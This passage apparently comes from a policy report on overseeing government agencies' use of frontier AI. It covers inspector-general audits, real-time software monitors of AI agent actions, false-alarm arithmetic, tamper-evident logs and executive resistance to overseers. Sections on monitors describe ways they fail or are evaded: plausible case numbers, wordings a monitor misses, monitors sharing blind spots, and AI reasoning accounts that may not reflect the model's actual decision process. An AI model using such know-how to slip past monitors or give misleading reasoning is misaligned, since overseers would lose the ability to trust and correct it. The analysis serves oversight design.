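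The inspector general then examined 29 other applications to see whether the problem was common. FBI rules require each application to have a file with a document supporting every factual statement. The FBI could not find four of these files, and auditors found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all of the other 25, an average of about 20 in each. In the final audit, in September 2021, they counted more than 400 failures to follow the rules on these files. Of more than 7,000 applications approved between 2015 and early 2020, at least 183 had missing or incomplete files.

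These figures overstate how badly the court was misled. The Justice Department and the FBI confirmed 209 errors in the 29 applications and considered only four material, meaning capable of affecting the court's decision. But they were judging their own work. Comparing an application with its supporting file is also better at catching unsupported statements than omitted facts, and omissions were a large part of the Page case.

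This case is the closest to officials' use of AI because it involved secret government action against a person who could not know about it. It also suggests a risk in O'Keefe's proposal, because Congress too would rely on a description written by the people who wanted to use the system.

### Capture and the burden of proof

The table compares the cases in which the outcome is public.

| | What overseers saw | What they could do | What they did |
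|---|---|---|---|
| **S&Ls after the 1983 move** | Very little, with two supervisors for almost 500 institutions | Press boards to fix problems; Washington could issue orders | Little until 250 outsiders arrived in 1986 |
| **Silicon Valley Bank** | Many of the main weaknesses, at least 16 months before the run | Lower ratings and take enforcement action | Lowered ratings late; never delivered the agreement |
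| **Davis-Besse** | Signs of corrosion, which they did not understand | NRC could order a shutdown | Drafted an order over cracks, then compromised |
| **Carter Page** | Only what the FBI told the court | Refuse the surveillance | Approved it four times |

When overseers fail to act, the usual explanation is capture, meaning that they have come to share the outlook of the people they inspect. To reduce this risk, the NRC limits resident inspectors to seven years at one plant and discourages them from joining social activities with the plant's employees (NRC, 2022).

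The evidence for capture in these cases is weaker than one might expect. Gopalan and colleagues found that banks became less safe after nearby supervisors' offices closed. If those supervisors had mostly been captured, the closures should have made little difference or even made the banks safer. The study concluded that the benefits of local supervision outweighed any conflict of interest. At Davis-Besse, GAO mainly blamed a lack of knowledge, poor communication and a shortage of staff. The inspectors accepted FirstEnergy's explanations too readily, which may be a mild form of capture, but a newcomer who knew as little about boric acid might have done the same.

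In both the Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank cases, much of the reluctance to act came from the overseers' own agencies. The inspector general criticized senior NRC officials over the delayed shutdown, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors worried about what their own policymakers would support. Moving inspectors to a new site every few years would not solve either problem. An embedded team watching an agency's AI could be just as cautious if its superiors expected it to be nearly certain before stopping anything.

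Who has to prove the case may matter more. Before the shutdown at Davis-Besse, NRC staff felt they needed strong grounds to close the plant. After workers found the hole, FirstEnergy had to convince the NRC that the plant was safe to reopen, which took two years and cost the company about $640 million. The NRC had the same legal powers throughout, but closing the plant shifted the burden of proof to its owner. A rule that an agency must justify restarting a suspended AI system would shift the burden in the same way, but someone would still have to order the first suspension.

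Prior approval puts the burden on officials, who may not act until they persuade the court. But it also lets them control what the court sees. A judge who could have inspected the FBI's files, or heard from a lawyer with access to them, would have had a better chance of finding the errors about Page. For an AI system, whoever approves it would need the records of earlier tests and uses, including those the agency would prefer to leave out.

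Inspectors general investigated afterwards in three of these cases. At Silicon Valley Bank and Davis-Besse they examined the overseers, but in the Page case the inspector general examined the FBI, not the court that had approved its applications. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) came out 199 days after the bank failed and recommended, among other changes, that supervisors of large banks focus on future risks as well as current financial indicators. The NRC's chairman, Meserve, sent its inspector general a hostile letter but agreed that staff should have documented their decision sooner. The report on Carter Page had the largest effect. The surveillance court demanded an explanation, and the FBI's director ordered more than 40 changes to how the bureau prepares and checks its applications.

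## Whether software can watch AI decisions as they happen

Overseers of a frontier AI system could have every record and still miss an abuse, because the system may do more in a day than one person could read in a year. Oversight failed for different reasons at Davis-Besse, where inspectors saw signs of corrosion they did not understand, and in the surveillance of Carter Page, where the judges who approved it never saw the FBI's files.

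Suppose an agency's AI agents carry out a million actions a day, such as searching databases, sending emails and updating case files. If checking each one took 30 seconds, the agency would need more than 1,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. Ten reviewers could check a random 1%, but if 10 of the million actions were abusive, they would find one only about every ten days. Australia requires agencies to name officials accountable for their AI, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that those officials cannot attend to each action once an agency uses agents at scale.

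Software can record every action in an audit log, compare each entry with the rules and with a user's normal behavior, and send suspicious cases to a person. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary, so software that only flags cases does the monitoring and leaves the intervening to a person. The European Union's AI Act also treats recording and oversight separately. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that one article requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, while another requires their designers to make it possible for people to oversee them. An agency that keeps a complete log still lacks human oversight if nobody reads it.

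### One request, from the log to a decision

In the earlier example, an official asks a model approved for finding tax fraud which tax officials have been talking to journalists. Suppose the agency's rules allow a search of employees' communications only with a case number and a lawyer's approval.

The log needs enough detail to test that rule. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends recording what the user asked, which tools the agent used and with what settings, what the tools returned, and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. Here the log would also need the case number and the approval. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a log leaves out a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether an action broke the rule, regardless of what else was recorded.

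In this invented case, the log has the right fields and the software checks them before the agent acts.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| **10:02:14** | The official types the request, and the agent prepares to search staff phone and email records for contacts with reporters |
| **10:02:15** | The software finds no case number or approval, holds the search, and sends a copy of the log entry to overseers outside the agency |
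| **10:25** | A reviewer opens the flag and reads the official's earlier requests, including one for a list of reporters who cover the agency |
| **10:50** | The official tells the reviewer that this is a leak inquiry, but the agency's lawyers know of no such inquiry |
| **11:30** | The reviewer asks an engineer to suspend the official's account and sends the evidence to the inspector general (IG) |
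| **2:00 p.m.** | The engineer suspends the account |

The software responded in a second, while the people took almost four hours. The delay did no harm because the search never ran. If the software had flagged the search without stopping it, the official would have had the names before the reviewer opened the file. The last step also depended on a willing engineer, because the reviewer, like the GAO overseers in the earlier design, could only ask for action.

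Software can make this kind of check quickly. Nian and colleagues describe a tool called Aegis that sits between an AI model and the tools it uses, and allows each action, blocks it or holds it for a person. It added a median delay of 8.3 thousandths of a second. It stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. The team tested its own software, and the attacks included data theft and attempts to trick the AI, but not improper requests from officials with valid accounts. The results show that speed need not be an obstacle, but they are weaker evidence that software can recognize an abuse of power.

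Software can easily spot a blank case number, but an official could pass that check by entering the number of a real but unrelated case. To catch this, the software would have to judge whether the search made sense for the case, which no simple rule can do. Another AI model could try, but it would sometimes be wrong.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Even a small error rate causes trouble when abuse is rare. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of abusive actions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent ones. On a day with a million actions, 10 of them abusive, it would produce these results:

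| | Abusive | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| **All actions** | 10 | 999,990 |
| **Flagged** | 9 | About 1,000 |
| **Not flagged** | 1 | About 998,990 |

Fewer than one in 100 flags would point to a real abuse. If each flag took ten minutes to review, the agency would need about 21 reviewers, which a large agency could afford. But each reviewer would handle almost 50 flags a day and see a real abuse only about once every two days. A reviewer who has just dismissed 100 false alarms may well dismiss the next flag even if it is real.

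At the 1.2% false-alarm rate from the Aegis test, the software would raise about 12,000 false flags a day, enough work for 250 people. That test was too small and too different to predict an agency's actual rate, but it shows how much the workload depends on a difference of about one percentage point.

An agency could reduce reviewers' load by running a second program over the flagged actions. If that program threw out 95% of the false alarms and one of the nine real abuses, about 58 cases would remain, of which 8, or about one in seven, would be real. Two reviewers could handle that many, but the agency would miss two abuses instead of one.

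The agency could also limit automatic holds to actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a file outside the government. If these made up 1% of all actions, the software would wrongly hold about ten a day. A reviewer could check other flagged actions later. Delays would then fall mainly on the actions that leave the least time to step in.

It also helps to judge a user's behavior over time instead of one action at a time. An official looking for the president's critics will probably make more than one search. A monitor that caught only 30% of improper searches would have a 97% chance of flagging at least one in a series of ten, if its mistakes were independent. But if the official had found a wording that the monitor always missed, all ten would get through.

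### Where the flags would go

In Forethought's July 2026 plan for mandatory logs, software would send suspicious cases to congressional committees or to courts like the one that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance. Forethought also wants GAO to have more capacity to audit AI in national security, and suggests adapting tools that already exist for auditing companies with large amounts of AI labor.

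Sending flags to a court or committee outside the agency would stop a manager from suppressing them. But neither could investigate 1,000 flags a day, so someone would have to sort them first. If the agency's own staff did the sorting, the manager could suppress a case at that stage. The court or committee would therefore need its own staff to sort the flags, with security clearances and enough knowledge of the agency to recognize ordinary work.

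In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, published on August 18, 2026, OpenAI promised democratic governments' oversight bodies $5 million over the next year to cover training, technical support and credits for its own products. The company also plans to test tools that help reviewers examine what an AI system received, what it produced and which tools it used when it contributed to a government decision.

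OpenAI says judging the government's conduct is not its role. The participating institutions would keep control of the evidence and findings, and only authorized government officials could see them. These limits matter because OpenAI also supplies AI for national security work, so its customers may include both an agency and the body investigating it.

OpenAI has other interests here too. Credits introduce potential customers to its products, and agencies may buy more AI if the public trusts the oversight. Its argument that manual oversight "cannot scale" is convincing on the arithmetic, but it is also an argument for buying more AI. The company says its tools will work with other companies' models "where feasible". An IG should probably insist on this compatibility so that it can check an OpenAI system with someone else's software.

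The sum is tiny compared with the American IG offices' combined budget of about $3.9 billion, and the program is also open to other democracies. The money could pay for some useful trials, but not for continuous monitoring across a government.

### What the Defense Department does now

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, reports that officials at the Defense Department, the largest federal department, counted 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. Officials thought the true total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

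GAO asked ten parts of the department, including the Army, Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, about one use of AI each. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents. Seven respondents said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Six had identified risks in operating the system, and four had not. GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department.

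The answers behind the seven-out-of-ten figure concern plans, and monitoring outputs can miss misuse. A team may monitor a target recognition system to see whether it mistakes trucks for tanks, but the same monitoring would reveal no problem if the system correctly identified people the government had no right to track.

The department's division for promoting what it calls Responsible AI, its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, is short of staff. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported that only three of the division's 10 authorized positions were filled in February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. The division's employees are not investigators, but they help the rest of the department test and monitor its systems.

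The department's council for coordinating Responsible AI also stopped meeting from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), officials from four of the ten components said they had problems during that time that coordination could have eased. A January 2026 strategy called for the department to adopt AI faster, but by April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were still unfinished. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staffing problem.

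### Who controls the log

A monitor depends on the records it receives, and the people it watches may control those records. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented firm that says a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the firm. In the agent's log, a user confirms one such email in a chat window, and the mail system's log shows that the email was sent. But the server that issues permissions has no approval for it. An auditor who had only the agent's log might have concluded that the firm had kept its promise.

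Zhao proposes fixing this by comparing records written by different systems. For the tax model, overseers could match the agent's log against the database's own record of every search. A search that appeared only in the database's record would suggest the agent's log was incomplete.

Digital signatures can reveal tampering with a log entry, but not an event that the system never recorded, like the early uses of the FBI's search filter. Some logs also include in each entry a mathematical fingerprint of the entry before it, so that a later change breaks the chain, but this method has the same limit. Somebody outside the agency should also hold a copy of the latest fingerprint, because an agency with the signing keys could otherwise rewrite the whole chain.

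Keeping a copy of the agency's log outside the agency matters more when the AI company's contract forbids it to retain data. The company could still screen each request as it arrived, but it could not review a month of past requests or give an investigator a second copy. These clauses have a legitimate purpose, which is to keep government secrets off the company's servers. Congress could keep the clauses and require the agency to send an encrypted copy of its log to a court or to GAO.

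Monitoring AI is difficult on classified networks. Some have no outside connection, so an alarm can reach only people with access to that network. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at workshops held by NIST, the federal standards agency, asked how anyone could monitor AI in such a setting. The Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available in its classified environment. Overseers would need their own cleared staff and computers inside the network, and the agency they oversee would probably control the building.

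Participants in the NIST workshops also noted that the record of a single task may be split across several systems, and that organizations often have no plan for what to do when a monitor finds something odd. It can also be hard to tell who was responsible. If one AI agent gives a task to another, the log may list the second agent but not the official who started the chain. Treasury reviewers found a similar problem when one employee looked at data on a colleague's screen.

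An agency may not want better records. Reed and colleagues observe that an organization that does little monitoring can plausibly claim ignorance, while one that monitors carefully creates evidence against itself and may have to act on it. An agency head who expects to do something improper has an even stronger reason to leave the monitor off. This is a good reason to require the log by law and to treat a gap in it as grounds for investigation.

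*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may contain whole tasks, the AI's reasoning and people's private data, which makes it a valuable target for hackers. Officials could also misuse the log. For example, a leader looking for whistleblowers could search it for employees who had asked an AI about their legal protections. Overseers would therefore have to log and limit their own searches.

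### Monitors with the same blind spots

An AI monitor may share the faults of the system it watches. Reed and colleagues warn that AI agents built on similar models and overlapping data may make the same mistakes even without communicating. If the tax agency used one model both to carry out searches and to check them, an official who described the hunt for journalists' sources as a routine security review might get it past both steps. A second monitor of the same kind would add little, even though the false-alarm arithmetic would make the pair look effective.

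Using another company's model as the monitor should help, but only partly, because companies train on much of the same material. Simple rules, such as flagging a missing case number, are a useful backup because they don't depend on a model's judgment, which a clever explanation could sway.

Monitors should also be careful with an AI system's written account of its reasoning, although Forethought counts on such accounts to make audits easier. Reed and colleagues warn that a model's explanation may be plausible without necessarily reflecting how it reached its decision. The system's actions, such as the search it ran and the file it sent, are better evidence.

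This weakness is less serious when the suspect is a person, because the official's request stays in the log whether or not the monitor interpreted it correctly, and someone can read it later.

### How logs shorten later audits

The software that checks an action can also write the record that an IG will need a year later. Nian and colleagues found that Aegis produced signed, linked records in the same process that blocked attacks. An agency that paid to monitor decisions as they happen would therefore get much of the evidence for a later audit at little extra cost.

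Such evidence saves time. In the earlier example of the stolen list of informants, the IG received a late tip and needed ten days to investigate, and the agency head acted one day after the sale. Suppose the IG spent four of those ten days obtaining records. With its own copy of the log, the IG could have issued the warning four days sooner, and the agency head could have acted three days before the sale.

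An IG can also use logs to look for abuses that the software or its reviewers missed. In the example with a million actions a day, the software misses one abuse a day, or about 365 a year. An IG could run better software over the old entries, look for patterns that took months to develop, and reread flags that reviewers had dismissed. If the reviewer in the tax case had believed the story about a leak inquiry, an auditor might still have discovered that no such inquiry existed.

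Later audits can improve monitoring by testing how much abuse the software misses. An agency cannot work out what share of abuses its software catches by counting flags, because flags do not show the abuses it missed. Auditors could have testers secretly submit 200 improper requests and see how many the software flagged. The result would apply only to the kinds of abuse the testers thought of, but it would be better evidence than the vendor's assurance.

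Without a steady supply of records, an audit can go out of date before anyone reads it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that findings about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. GAO's survey of the Defense Department closed on August 14, 2025, 14 months before the report came out. GAO updated its descriptions of the ten uses through March 2026, but they were still more than six months old on publication.

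Brundage and colleagues recommend that outside audits of AI companies combine continuous automated monitoring for things that change quickly, extra reviews after a major change or incident, and periodic deep audits of slower-moving matters such as management and safety culture. This combination would suit agencies too. Software might promptly detect that someone had connected the tax model to a new database, and an IG could spend the following months finding out why the agency's managers had allowed it.

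Watching a decision as it happens and reviewing it later both depend on the same log, so the choice between them is partly a false one. The choice still matters when an act can't be undone. A complete record of the sale of the informants' names might help convict the official, but only a hold placed before the sale could have protected the informants.

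## What happens when the executive resists its overseers

Audits by inspectors general (IGs), warnings from embedded teams and software holds all depend on overseers keeping their jobs and officials acting on their findings. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has dismissed many IGs, and the Pentagon has cut most of a program that placed advisers on civilian harm inside military commands. Few of these disputes were about AI, but anyone overseeing an agency's use of frontier AI could face the same resistance.

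### The dismissals

On the evening of January 24, 2025, four days after taking office, President Trump fired 17 IGs. They received identical emails that gave "changing priorities" as the reason, according to *Undoing Accountability* (Pasternak, 2026), a critical report for Public Citizen. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries* (2025) puts this first round lower, at 15 of the 25 Senate-confirmed IGs then serving. By March 2026, Trump had fired at least 21 since returning to office. Barack Obama and Joe Biden each removed one. Ronald Reagan dismissed every presidentially appointed IG on Inauguration Day in 1981, but reappointed five after members of both parties objected.

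Since 2008, the law has required the President to notify Congress 30 days before removing an IG, and since 2022 the notice must include detailed reasons specific to the case. Trump gave neither notice nor reasons when he fired IGs in January 2025. He said of them, "They're not my people," and called the firings "a very common thing to do."

Eight of them sued to get their jobs back. In September 2025 federal judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had obviously broken the law, but declined to reinstate them because they had not shown they would suffer irreparable harm. The next month Trump fired the IG of the Export-Import Bank, again without proper notice or reasons.

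Thirty days' notice can matter when the window is short. In the earlier informant-list example, the IG gets a tip on day 10 and issues a warning on day 20, ten days before the sale. If the President gave the legally required notice on day 12, the IG would stay until day 42 and could still send the warning. If the President instead fired the IG by email that day, the warning would depend on whoever took over. A President who expects a court to find the firing illegal but leave it in place has little reason to wait the 30 days.

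Some IGs lost their jobs soon after criticizing an agency or while preparing to do so. Trump fired the IG of the US Agency for International Development, Paul Martin, the day after Martin's office published an advisory on humanitarian aid. The acting IG at the Department of Education, René Rocque, told House committees on May 23, 2025, that the department was withholding documents and staff from her investigators, and Trump replaced her 12 days later. In November, Trump removed the acting IG of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, who was reportedly about to tell Congress that the agency was not cooperating. The timing suggests retaliation but doesn't prove it.

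In lawsuits over independent commissions, the administration has argued that the Constitution does not let Congress restrict the President's power to remove executive officials. That argument has some force for IGs too. Their agents can make arrests and search homes. Because voters can remove the President but not an IG who abuses those powers, the President needs some way to control the IG.

The White House budget office gave a harsher reason when it withheld money from the IGs' coordinating council at the start of October 2025. A spokesperson said the IGs had "become corrupt, partisan", and that some had lied to the public. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities found no evidence for the claim. Without the money, the council's website and more than two dozen IG sites went offline, including pages that told whistleblowers how to report wrongdoing. Two senior Republican senators, Chuck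 Grassley and Susan Collins, warned that the loss of funding would also end work that prevents fraud.

### Vacant posts and smaller staffs

In October 2025, more than three-quarters of the IG posts that the President fills were vacant. Career officials ran many of these offices as acting IGs and could see what had happened to their predecessors. Of the first eight IGs Trump appointed in the second term, six had held political or policy jobs in one of Trump's administrations, Pasternak reports. One of them, Christopher Fox, had advised the Director of National Intelligence before becoming the intelligence community's IG. Yet he later complained to Congress about agencies' delaying tactics, so a political background does not always make an IG compliant.

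The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities observed that few IGs had published investigations of alleged misconduct by the administration in its first nine months. A whistleblower at the Social Security Administration alleged that its acting IG had an informal policy of not criticizing DOGE. Fear may explain part of this silence, but most of the reviews described earlier also took longer than nine months. Exceptions included the tax IG's reports on dismissals at the Internal Revenue Service. By August 2026, *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026) could also cite canceled IG reports and deleted web pages, which are harder to explain by slow work.

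Staff losses are easier to measure. Pasternak's analysis of federal personnel data compares 2024 with 2026:

| IG office | Staff in 2024 | Staff in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Treasury** | 224 | 156 | −30% |
| **Veterans Affairs** | 1,179 | 990 | −16% |
| **Defense** | 1,874 | 1,616 | −14% |
| **Justice** | 574 | 500 | −13% |
| **Homeland Security** | 795 | 700 | −12% |

Staffing across all IG offices fell by about 12%. The Partnership for Public Service's figure of 19% is higher partly because it averages the offices in Cabinet departments, so a small office that shrank a lot counts as much as a large one. The administration did not single out IGs for these losses. Many employees left through a program that paid federal workers for months if they agreed to resign, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE ‘Starved’ Internal Watchdogs of Personnel, Democrats Say* (2026). But the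 Treasury's office, which lost the largest share of its staff, was the one auditing DOGE's access to the payment systems.

### Homeland Security's closed databases

An IG who keeps the job can still lose access to records. Joseph Cuffari, the IG of the Department of Homeland Security, kept his job through the January 2025 firings, but on March 2, 2026, he wrote to Congress that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office's work. Peters (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, attached the letter to one of his own.

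Cuffari listed 11 cases. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had let the IG's office use its main enforcement database for about ten years, then ended that access in November 2025. Other parts of the department supplied extracts from their databases but refused direct access, so auditors could not check whether anything was missing. In a criminal investigation with national security implications, agents had been waiting 11 months for access to a counterintelligence database. Cuffari said the department's conditions for access would have revealed details of the case to people who might be connected to it.

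The department's general counsel, James Percival, replied that the office had to justify its requests more fully, and set out six factors for judging them. He also suggested that the IG was inclined to go on fishing expeditions. Kristi Noem, then the Secretary, denied blocking any investigation and said Cuffari needed to provide details. Cuffari answered that the six factors had no basis in the Inspector General Act.

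The Act allows the department to refuse only if another statute expressly limits the IG's access, or if the Secretary gives written reasons for withholding the records to protect national security or similar interests. The department had used neither ground. The IG would have had to send a written refusal to Congress within 30 days, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth (2026). By asking for more justification instead, the department could delay the work without having to defend a refusal. Noem also asked for a list of all the IG's open matters, including criminal investigations, to consider whether to end any of them, a power no Homeland Security secretary had ever used.

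Government Executive's *Homeland Security Department is stonewalling watchdog investigations, GOP senator alleges* (2026) reports that in 2024 a panel of IGs and other officials found that Cuffari had abused his authority and committed substantial misconduct, mostly over an investigation of former employees. His record is a reason to check the complaint carefully, but the letter includes database names and dates that the department could disprove if they were wrong. One blocked review concerned the 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump, so the department was not simply shielding the President from embarrassment.

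The day after the letter, Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, accused Noem of stonewalling and threatened to hold up Senate business until the department answered. Markwayne Mullin has since replaced Noem as Secretary. Tully Legal (2026) reports that in July 2026 Cuffari opened a review of how the department had reassigned senior staff under Noem. An IG can sometimes outlast officials who obstruct the office, but it is unclear whether the department has restored access to the databases.

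As with other databases, an agency could give the IG only extracts from an AI system's audit log. It could then leave out the improper requests, and the IG would have no way to notice. The two reviews of DOGE at the Treasury depended on logs that the bureau was willing to share.

### The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams

Embedded overseers can be even easier to remove, as the Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response program shows. The department started it in 2022, after years of civilian deaths in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere, and planned to complete 133 actions by the end of September 2025.

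Its staff worked inside the military's regional commands. Before a strike, some mapped where civilians lived and which buildings and services they relied on. Others formed "red teams", which questioned the planners' assumptions, including whether they had identified a target correctly. After a strike, staff assessed reports of civilian casualties and passed on lessons. They advised commanders, who made the decisions. A team embedded to watch AI-assisted targeting might do much the same work.

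In early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the top commanders to choose between cutting the civilian-protection program's staff by 65%, keeping only a small office near the Pentagon, and ending the program. Nine chose the 65% cut, the mildest option. The other two, who ran the nuclear and cyber commands, rejected all three and asked to keep the whole program, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), ProPublica reporting carried by Defense One. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, warned that cuts would make it more likely to misidentify targets. Hegseth considered the focus on civilians "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality", according to current and former officials. The Army's acting secretary called the program redundant.

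By the time the war with Iran began, a staff of just under 200 had shrunk to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command, which had said it needed at least nine of its 16 specialists, had one left. Senators later asked whether the cuts contributed to the strike on the school in Minab, but the published evidence is not enough to tell.

The program shrank before Hegseth announced any decision on its future. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that the Pentagon's policy office and the Army proposed major cuts in February 2025, and that he had not announced his answer by April 2026. In the meantime, the program's steering committee stopped meeting, the Army stopped paying for a database of civilian casualties, and staff left. One command had given up most of its team by March 2025. An official at another command did not want to spend money on a program that might soon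 change.

Two parts of the program survived because Congress had required them in separate statutes: a policy on civilian casualties and a research and training office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. In May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal the requirement for the center. The center stayed open, but its staff fell from 40 to nine by the end of the year and was still nine in July 2026, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). The center has also been developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments.

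The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, argued that the department was obeying both statutes because it had put a senior official in charge and the center still had full-time staff. The IG's office replied that the statutes also require the official to oversee compliance and the center to do particular work, as Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* (2026) explains. Its author works for a group that campaigns to protect civilians in war. A law requiring an embedded office to exist can stop a secretary from abolishing it but may not stop the secretary from leaving it too small to do its job.

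The IG's report came out on May 13, 2026, fifteen months after the proposed cuts and more than ten weeks after the Minab strike. Its recommendations were still unresolved because neither the policy office nor the Joint Staff had proposed steps that satisfied the IG. On the day the report came out, Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army secretary, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm."

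The program may partly return. In April 2026 Colby proposed rebuilding it with 70 full-time staff, or 35% of the original number. That is about the size nine commanders had reluctantly accepted a year earlier. One defense official told ProPublica that the program would be dead without the commanders. Embedded overseers may therefore last longer if the people they watch find them useful, although an official misusing an AI system would want them removed.

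WNMU-FM reported in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026) that the Pentagon was still considering the plan at the end of August. Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States sent nobody to a September meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, which was part of an effort it had helped found.

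### How easily each check can be removed

The table compares four kinds of check. The first two rows draw on the cases above, while the last two rest mostly on reasoning, because nobody has yet built such safeguards for government AI.

| | Formal way to remove it | Easier way around it | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IG protected by statute** | President gives Congress 30 days' notice and reasons | Fire the IG at once, leave the post vacant or withhold records | An office with legal powers and an acting head |
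| **Office created by policy** | Secretary cancels the policy | Stop the funding and let staff leave | Very little |
| **Approval rule with criminal penalties** | Congress repeals the law | Misdescribe the system, or decline to prosecute | A crime that later prosecutors could charge |
| **Log held by another branch** | Congress repeals the duty to send it | Stop sending entries, or use a system that keeps no log | Every entry already sent |

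An IG's office can continue its oversight after its head is fired. Trump fired the Pentagon's IG, among others, in January 2025, and the successor had earlier ties to the administration. The office still finished its evaluation of the civilian-harm program and told the Pentagon's leaders that they might be breaking the law.

A ban on using AI without Congress's approval would stay in force whoever the President fired. Its weakness is enforcement, because the prosecutors work for the President, who can also pardon offenders. But federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges, which can be longer than an administration has left. An AI company would have to consider how the next administration might treat it, and could refuse to supply a system that Congress had not approved.

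If a court or GAO holds a copy of the log, the executive branch can stop sending new entries but cannot destroy those it has already sent. The budget office has told agencies not to "feel compelled to cooperate at all with GAO", according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. It also took down spending data that the law required it to publish, and lawsuits later forced it to disclose them. The lawsuits took time, but outsiders knew the data were missing and could point to a clear legal duty. A gap in a log would be similarly easy to notice, whereas outsiders learned of Homeland Security's closed databases mainly because Cuffari complained.

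Congress could make an agency's approval to use an AI system lapse whenever log entries stop reaching its overseers. Officials who cut off their overseers' access to the log would then lose the legal authority to use the system.

### What Congress can protect

The usual ways to protect an overseer are a fixed term, a rule that the President may remove the person only for cause, a protected budget and direct access to Congress or a court. A fixed term does little alone, because the President can fire someone in the middle of it. A for-cause rule would be stronger, because it would have ruled out "changing priorities" as a reason for removing an IG, though it would not have protected one who had committed serious misconduct.

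*Trump v. Slaughter*, the June 2026 ruling on independent commissions, makes such a rule risky. The Supreme Court reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to remove the officials who use it. An agency uses that power when it enforces a law against private parties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). That description might not cover an IG who only audited the government, but an IG whose agents arrest contractors would be harder to exclude.

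The Court did not decide how far its reasoning applies to "inferior officers", who work under a superior below the President. Older cases let Congress restrict the removal of some inferior officers whom department heads appoint. The President appoints 36 of the IGs and agency heads appoint most of the others, so Congress may have more room to protect the second group from removal. But an IG may be less willing to investigate the agency head who appointed them.

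On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court made an exception for governors of the Federal Reserve, upholding their protection because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition". A new office to oversee AI could hardly claim a comparable history. The Court also left in place an injunction that had kept Lisa Cook in office during her lawsuit, whereas the fired IGs did not keep their posts during theirs. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before upheld an injunction against a President's removal of an executive officer, the ABA Journal reports.

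Congress still has ways to make firing overseers less useful. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could forbid a commission to act without a minimum number of members, or without votes from both parties. Suppose an agency needed a bipartisan commission's approval every six months to keep using an AI system. If the President fired the commissioners, nobody could renew the approval, and the agency would have to stop using the system when it expired. The President could nominate friendlier commissioners, but the Senate would have to confirm them. This design avoids the ruling on removal, though the courts have not tested it for AI, and a dispute over nominees could shut down a useful system.

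Appropriating money is also not enough to protect a budget, since the budget office withheld funds that were available to the IGs' council. Just Security reports that Congress provided $11.6 million for civilian-harm work in fiscal year 2026, far less than the $72.8 million the Pentagon once estimated it needed, and that it is unclear whether the department spent the money on that work. The article urges Congress to fund specific posts and add safeguards on how the money is used. GAO can sue over withheld funds, but a team that has lost its staff may take years to rebuild.

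Moving an overseer out of the executive branch would put it beyond the President's removal power. An office that answered to Congress, as GAO does, could hold logs, audit them and publish its findings, but it would need the agency's cooperation or a court order to get more records.

IGs already report to Congress, so it matters who chairs the committees that receive their reports. Cuffari's letter went to the Republican chairs and the senior Democrats of three committees, but the chairs largely control hearings and subpoenas. Democrats take over both houses in January 2027, and the law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. The new chairs will have more reason to pursue an IG's report of obstruction. They could demand records and question officials in public, but the President could still veto a new law to stop the misuse.
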